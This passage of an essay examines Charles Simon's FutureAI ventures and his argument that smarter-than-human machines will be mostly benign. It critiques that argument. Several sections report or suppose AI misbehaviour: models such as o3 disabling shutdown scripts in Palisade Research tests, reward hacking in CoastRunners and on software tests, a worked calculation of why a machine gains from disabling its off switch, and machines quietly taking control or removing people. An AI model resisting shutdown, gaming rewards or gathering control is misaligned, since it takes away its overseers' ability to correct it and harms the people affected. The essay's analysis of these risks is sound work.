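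No Form D has turned up for FutureAI. American companies that sell shares privately often file this form with the Securities and Exchange Commission, stating the type of security, the amount raised and the number of investors. Its absence proves little, since a company that sells shares only to its founder can usually rely on an exemption that doesn't require the form, and some startups never file one anyway.

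Besides sponsoring the conference, FutureAI gave a grant of undisclosed size to a Temple University project on the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which reasons from incomplete knowledge. FutureAI planned to merge features of NARS into its own graph. Funding other people's research is unusual for a startup with $2 million and no known customers, but it would fit a founder spending his own money on a subject he loves.

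Santilli made a similar guess, that FutureAI was something Simon did for fun in retirement, and added "Well done". He was less sure about the project as a whole, writing that it sometimes felt "scammy" and sometimes "fun and right". He was worried that FutureAI was not a non-profit and that he couldn't see how it would make money. He also suspected that the company's demonstration video showed a version of Brain Simulator II that the public couldn't get.

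He gave no evidence that FutureAI had deceived anyone, and anyone could download the main program for free and inspect its code. His suspicion about a private version has some support, because Simon later warned that the commercial code had not been completely transferred.

### Why was there so little money?

Simon explained on the podcast that FutureAI used shortcuts, such as ready-made code for judging depth, because its ideas would otherwise take too long to test. Even if he knew exactly how to write a human brain in software and did it in three years, he said, the program would need another three years to become as capable as a three-year-old, and three-year-olds are "not particularly marketable". It might then need twenty more years of experience to be useful. He said nobody wants to wait 25 years to find out whether an idea was right, and he hoped the shortcuts would reduce the wait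 to about three years.

He made a similar complaint in *To evolve, AI must face its limitations* (TechTalks, 2022), where he wrote that nobody had been willing to put millions of dollars and years of development into software that could do what any three-year-old can. Four months earlier, FutureAI had announced $2 million for roughly that purpose. He may have thought the sum too small to count, or he may not have been counting his own money. In a reply to a reader's comment on the article, he blamed the billions of dollars already invested in deep learning, which he said made the industry resist change.

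A lack of convincing results explains FutureAI's shortage of money at least as well as investors' impatience does. Few investors will wait 25 years, but a machine that could learn like a three-year-old would be extremely valuable even before it had learned much, because its owner could make as many copies as they liked. Simon also argued on the podcast that every small step towards AGI would find buyers, since people would welcome a smarter Alexa or a better vision system. If so, FutureAI should have been able to sell some part of Sallie long before the whole was finished.

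### The Future AI Society

On 2 April 2024, Simon introduced a new organisation, the Future AI Society (2024), to carry on the work. It is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but operates entirely online. It offers free and paid memberships, holds online events and provides books and videos about human intelligence and common sense. Its main project at the start was Brain Simulator III, and it also promoted Brain Simulator II as a tool for studying neurons. Simon, named as founder in the announcement, said he wanted to "democratize AI development".

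This arrangement suits the work better than a startup did. Volunteers can spend years on a program that nobody would buy, and a non-profit supported by its members doesn't have to promise them a product. But it has far less money to pay developers than a company with investors, so progress depends on how many people volunteer.

By March 2026, the Future AI Society was supporting Brain Simulator Thought and holding regular, free online development meetings open to anyone. The program's MIT licence lets people use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. Testing and documentation were still unfinished, and the developers had not published a packaged release.

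Simon's current position is unclear. The program's introductory page doesn't list a leader for the project or the Society. The unsigned 2025 article about connecting the UKS to language models appears to be his, so he was probably still active then. FutureAI seems to have announced nothing since March 2023, and it is unclear whether the company still operates. The account that hosts the Society's programs on the code-sharing site GitHub is still called "FutureAIGuru".

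## Why does Simon expect machines smarter than people to be mostly benign?

Simon thinks people fear intelligent machines mainly because they imagine them with human drives. He argues that a machine that needs no food, land or mate would have little reason to fight anyone for them, and that its designers could give it better goals. He made this case in *Will Computers Revolt?* and repeated it, with small changes, in articles and interviews over the next four years, though the same works also contain some much darker predictions.

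### The book and its reviewers

According to Content Engine's *New Book by AI Expert Focuses on Computers Exceeding Human Intelligence* (2021), a copy of a press release, Simon first wrote the book in the 1980s to accompany the original Brain Simulator. He returned to it in the early 2000s but again did not finish it, then published it through his Future AI imprint in autumn 2018. Kirkus Reviews dates it to 30 September and the bookseller's listing to 30 October, but they give different ISBNs and may describe different formats. Simon reissued the book in June 2021.

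It opens by asking whether you would still be the same person if someone replaced every neuron in your brain with an artificial one that worked identically. Philosophers have discussed versions of this question since at least 1980. Simon thinks a neuron is an electrochemical device, so transistors and capacitors could in theory do its job. If he is right, a machine can think. But a copied brain would presumably keep its owner's fears and ambitions, so the thought experiment doesn't show that such a machine would be safe. Simon's argument for safety requires a machine that is "useful to us rather than being like us", as he put it in the second edition.

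The first edition has three parts, in which Simon argues that thinking machines are inevitable, explains how brains and computers work, and considers how people and machines might live together. The second edition adds a part on the software that might produce intelligent behaviour. Both include a story told by a machine. Simon also argues that self-aware machines should have basic rights and that disconnecting one could be immoral.

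Reviewers liked the book, but its publisher, Simon's own imprint, paid a small fee for at least two of the reviews. Both were for Foreword's Clarion service, which discloses the fees. Susan Waggoner gave the first edition four out of five, calling it thoughtful but saying the long middle part went overboard in comparing brains with computers. Michelle Anne Schingler later gave the second edition the same rating and found some of the illustrations crude.

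Kirkus praised Simon's accessible prose and grasp of neuroscience and philosophy, and found no faults. Kirkus usually reviews books like this through its paid programme for self-published authors, so Simon probably paid for that review too. Publishers Weekly reviewed the book through BookLife, its service for self-published books. That review praised the blend of philosophy and science but called the neuroscience a "lengthy but useful digression". BookLife sells some reviews and offers others free, and it is unclear which kind this was. None of the four reviewers examined whether Simon's reassurance about dangerous machines was justified.

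### The argument

Simon set out his reasoning most fully in a 2019 article for the journal *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*, which he adapted from a chapter of the book. With his later additions, it comes to six claims:

1. AGI is inevitable, because people will pay for every improvement that leads to it.
2. It will arrive so gradually that nobody will notice when it matches human intelligence.
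3. Machines will not need most of what people fight over, such as land, food and mates.
4. Energy is the exception, because people and machines both need it.
5. Designers will choose the first machines' goals and can pick harmless ones, such as gathering and spreading knowledge.
6. The main danger is human misuse, which will last only until the machines know enough to refuse.

### Is AGI inevitable?

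In VentureBeat's *The gradual march to AGI*, Simon relied on his point that every step towards AGI, such as a smarter voice assistant, would find buyers. Developers who build such components on a common data structure can connect them, and the combination may eventually become an AGI. He expected this within a decade, whereas in the book he had allowed 5 to 20 years, or 2023 to 2038.

A market for every part does not guarantee that the parts will fit together. Simon himself gave a good example in INFORMS's *If It Only Had a Brain* (2023). Computer vision was not good enough for safe driving, so carmakers added radar and laser sensors, which solved their immediate problem but weakened the incentive to improve the vision. Still, companies have since spent enormous sums on general-purpose AI, so he was largely right about demand, although they built it with the huge datasets he considered a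 dead end.

Demand also doesn't determine what governments will allow. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argued that humanity can and should choose not to build AGI. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In Digital Trends' *Computers will soon outsmart us. Does that make an A.I. rebellion inevitable?*, Simon had named the institute among the groups he expected to steer AGI "into safer territory". Simon opposed a ban, writing in a 2020 article for INFORMS that it would only move development to countries and organisations that ignored it, and that an open process was the only safe course.

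The seriousness of that objection depends partly on how much hardware AGI needs. Inspectors could probably find a data centre that draws as much power as a city. But Simon believes a desktop computer would be enough for AGI, and inspectors would have little hope of finding every desktop.

### Would a gradual change be a safe one?

Simon's prediction that AGI would arrive gradually has held up well. Models now prove new theorems, but people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In early 2023, Simon wrote that AI would become superhuman in some areas while lagging in others, and asked whether a system that passes graduate exams but can't make coffee counts as generally intelligent. He expected the disagreement to continue for perhaps a decade after credible experts first declared that AGI had arrived.

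Simon found the slow pace reassuring because it would give people time to adapt and add safeguards. In the journal article, he described how the handover might happen. Executives and generals would consult computers, find the machines' advice better than their own judgment, and increasingly rely on it. A president would be unlikely to unplug a computer that had helped win the election. The machines would gain control "not by force but because we listen to their advice", and if they were patient, most people would never notice.

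Other writers describe almost the same process as a disaster. Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas, who led a 2025 study of what they called gradual disempowerment, warned that even slow advances in AI could erode human control over society's core systems, according to a news report reproduced in DebateUS's *A.I. Daily #2*. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, also expected a messy series of improvements to blur the line between narrow AI and AGI, but noted that many experts expect AGI to start improving itself rapidly. If people don't notice when AI crosses that line, they won't know when to apply the safeguards meant for AGI.

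Simon compared the handover to the replacement of *Homo erectus* by *Homo sapiens*. By his dates the two species overlapped for more than 50,000 years, so no individual could have seen the change happening, and he knew of no evidence that *sapiens* had deliberately exterminated *erectus*. The example supports his point that a change of dominant species can be slow and unplanned, but it also shows that the species being replaced can die out, as *erectus* did.

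### What would the machines need?

Simon says an AGI needs raw materials, factories to build more machines, and energy. People need air, water, food, living space and energy, so energy is the only need the two have in common. On Adventures in Machine Learning, he said viewers of films about killer robots should ask what people have that the robots want.

The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the argument that intermediate goals such as acquiring resources and staying switched on help a machine reach its final goal, whatever that goal is. Steve Omohundro developed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom did so in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The AI researcher Connor Leahy made the same point on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2023, adding that it does not require the machine to hate anyone.

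Simon's proposed goal of gathering knowledge is a good test because there is always more to know. Larger telescopes, more laboratories and faster computers would all help, but they take land, metal and power, and data centres often use water for cooling. Energy is a much larger exception than it looks because nearly everything people need takes energy to produce, and many ways of producing energy take up land. Simon expected advanced machines to find people "about as interesting as trees", but people cut down trees without hostility towards them.

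Simon wrote that an AGI with good backups is practically immortal, so it has no need to protect itself from being switched off. He added that developers would abandon any design that resisted replacement. But an AGI could still have reason to stay on, because a machine in storage isn't gathering knowledge and its replacement may have different goals.

A machine can have a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. Suppose it completes its task with probability *s* if it keeps running, and people will switch it off first with probability *q*. Its chance of success is (1 − *q*)*s*. If it can disable the switch, the chance rises to *s*, a gain of *qs*. With *s* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2, the chance rises from 72% to 90%. The gain is positive for any task. Designers can cancel it by setting a penalty greater than *qs* for interfering with the switch, but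 only if the machine learns to treat it as a penalty.

Some experimental evidence supports Omohundro's argument. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and o3 occasionally did so even when told to allow the shutdown. The models may have resisted shutdown only to finish the problems, but that is what Omohundro's argument predicts. The result also counts against Simon's claim that machines would have an urge for self-preservation only if someone explicitly programmed it.

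Simon isn't consistent on this point either. He expected AGIs to hunt down rogue machines and destroy every backup, and thought this prospect would deter others from misbehaving, but it would deter only machines that care whether they survive.

Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. This argument would be a stronger defence than any of Simon's, but he can't easily use it because he holds that AGIs are "necessarily goal-directed systems".

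### Why would a smarter machine refuse?

Simon's main worry is what people will do with the first AGIs. In TechTalks' *Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and national security* (2022), he thought hostile states, terrorists and corporations were more likely to use them to shape public opinion, manipulate markets, spy and blackmail than to send out armed robots. He told AI Time Journal in 2020 that a malicious AGI would do much the same, because installing leaders who obey it is cheaper than a war.

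He expected the danger to last only for "the first few AGI generations". He didn't say how long that is, but his other forecasts allow a rough estimate. He suggested that machines might become a million times more powerful in the 30 years after AGI emerges, which is about 20 doublings, or one every 18 months. If each generation is twice as powerful as the last, three generations would take four and a half years. Elsewhere in the article he allowed "a few years" for a single doubling, which would bring the total closer to ten years. Either period is long enough for someone to use the machines to rig an election. He also expected only a few huge machines at first, so a small number of owners would control them all.

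Simon thought the danger would end because an AGI would soon be smart enough to see that its owner's plans were a bad idea. But rigging an election may benefit the person who wins it. A smarter machine would foresee the consequences better, but whether it tried to avoid them would depend on its goals. This is what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Simon had accepted something close to it in the journal article, where he wrote that a system's behaviour is "entirely the consequence of the goals".

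Simon claimed that "properly-programmed AGIs will simply refuse". That makes refusal depend on the programming, which a despot who builds an AGI controls. Refusal doesn't require superhuman intelligence, since developers already train language models to refuse many harmful requests, but a despot could leave that training out.

Simon also expected mature machines to judge requests by the machines' own common good. That would protect people when human and machine interests coincide, as he thought they would over nuclear war. But he admitted that AGIs "might just not care" about disease, famine and drought.

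In an AI Time Journal interview that the magazine's listing dates to May 2020, Simon said that if people create AGIs as "machines of conquest", those machines might one day choose to conquer us. This argument is stronger than the one about the short period of misuse and undermines it, because a machine built for conquest may still pursue conquest after its owner loses control of it.

It also conflicts with Simon's advice in an undated opinion article for HSToday, where he wrote that the best way to stop a bad AGI is with a good one, and that the West must build AGI first for national security. A race between military powers seems one of the likelier ways to produce machines of conquest.

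### Can designers choose the goals?

Simon wanted AGIs to have goals about being "pleasant, useful and safe", and assumed that they would end up with the goals their designers chose. In his account of training, developers define the right answers, and the program repeats whatever moves it towards them. Much current training works roughly like this, but it rewards behaviour, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to write good code or to cheat on the tests.

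Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an early example for OpenAI in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). Researchers had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into others, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The researchers wanted it to win races but had rewarded it for points. A designer who rewards an AGI for seeming pleasant, useful and safe could make the same mistake.

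Simon had partial answers to this kind of problem. He accepted that technologies have unintended consequences, and he made his forecast conditional on "appropriate safeguards". He also expected the market to help, because he thought nobody would buy a disagreeable AGI. The market can remove faults that customers notice, but a customer may be pleased with a model that cuts corners to finish a job. He wrote that "we can only hope" developers make an off switch a priority.

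Simon's forecast therefore depends heavily on a technique that nobody has yet made reliable. Mandel's *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (2023) stated that no reliable method existed for keeping an AGI's goals aligned with human ones. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* reported that the few researchers working on ways to keep control of AI were finding it far harder than expected. Methods have since improved but remain imperfect.

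Simon was more careful in 2020, when he wrote that the risks were "very real, but calamity is not inevitable". These objections don't refute that claim, but it is much weaker than saying that machines will be mostly benign. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would also draw a different lesson from it, since he argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that uncertainty about an extreme risk is a reason for precaution.

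### A peaceful future with fewer people

Even the outcome Simon considers good is unsettling. The journal article describes a distant future in which people live comfortably but "(probably) with a much smaller population", and machines care for them roughly as people care for pets. He wrote that machines will not tolerate destructive people and that the few who cannot be constructive "will be removed". He didn't say how they would be removed or who would decide.

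He also imagined machines intervening if people failed to deal with overpopulation, pollution or energy shortages. If the machines imposed something like China's birth limits on the whole world, he wrote, people might see it as equivalent to genocide. If they rationed energy and many people died, it might look like an act of war, especially if the machines had kept enough for themselves. He urged people to solve these problems first, because the machines' "values may not coincide with our own".

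This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people and machines have little to fight about. Simon's picture is peaceful mainly in that nobody wins a war. He wrote that some readers would find it bleak. In the second edition of the book, he wrote that humanity's "best hope" was that the machines would find us interesting but concentrate on their own future.

### His views since 2023

Simon's view of the danger doesn't seem to have changed, though he has written little about it since 2022. In his INFORMS article of February 2023 and in Simon (2023), published later that month in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, he repeated that AGI will come gradually because the market wants it, but didn't discuss whether it will be dangerous. The Future AI Society announcement of April 2024 presented common sense for AI as the organisation's cause.

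His last detailed statement on risk therefore seems to be the TechTalks article, published nine days after ChatGPT's release. He was still writing about hypothetical machines, and he doesn't appear to have commented publicly on how real ones have behaved since.
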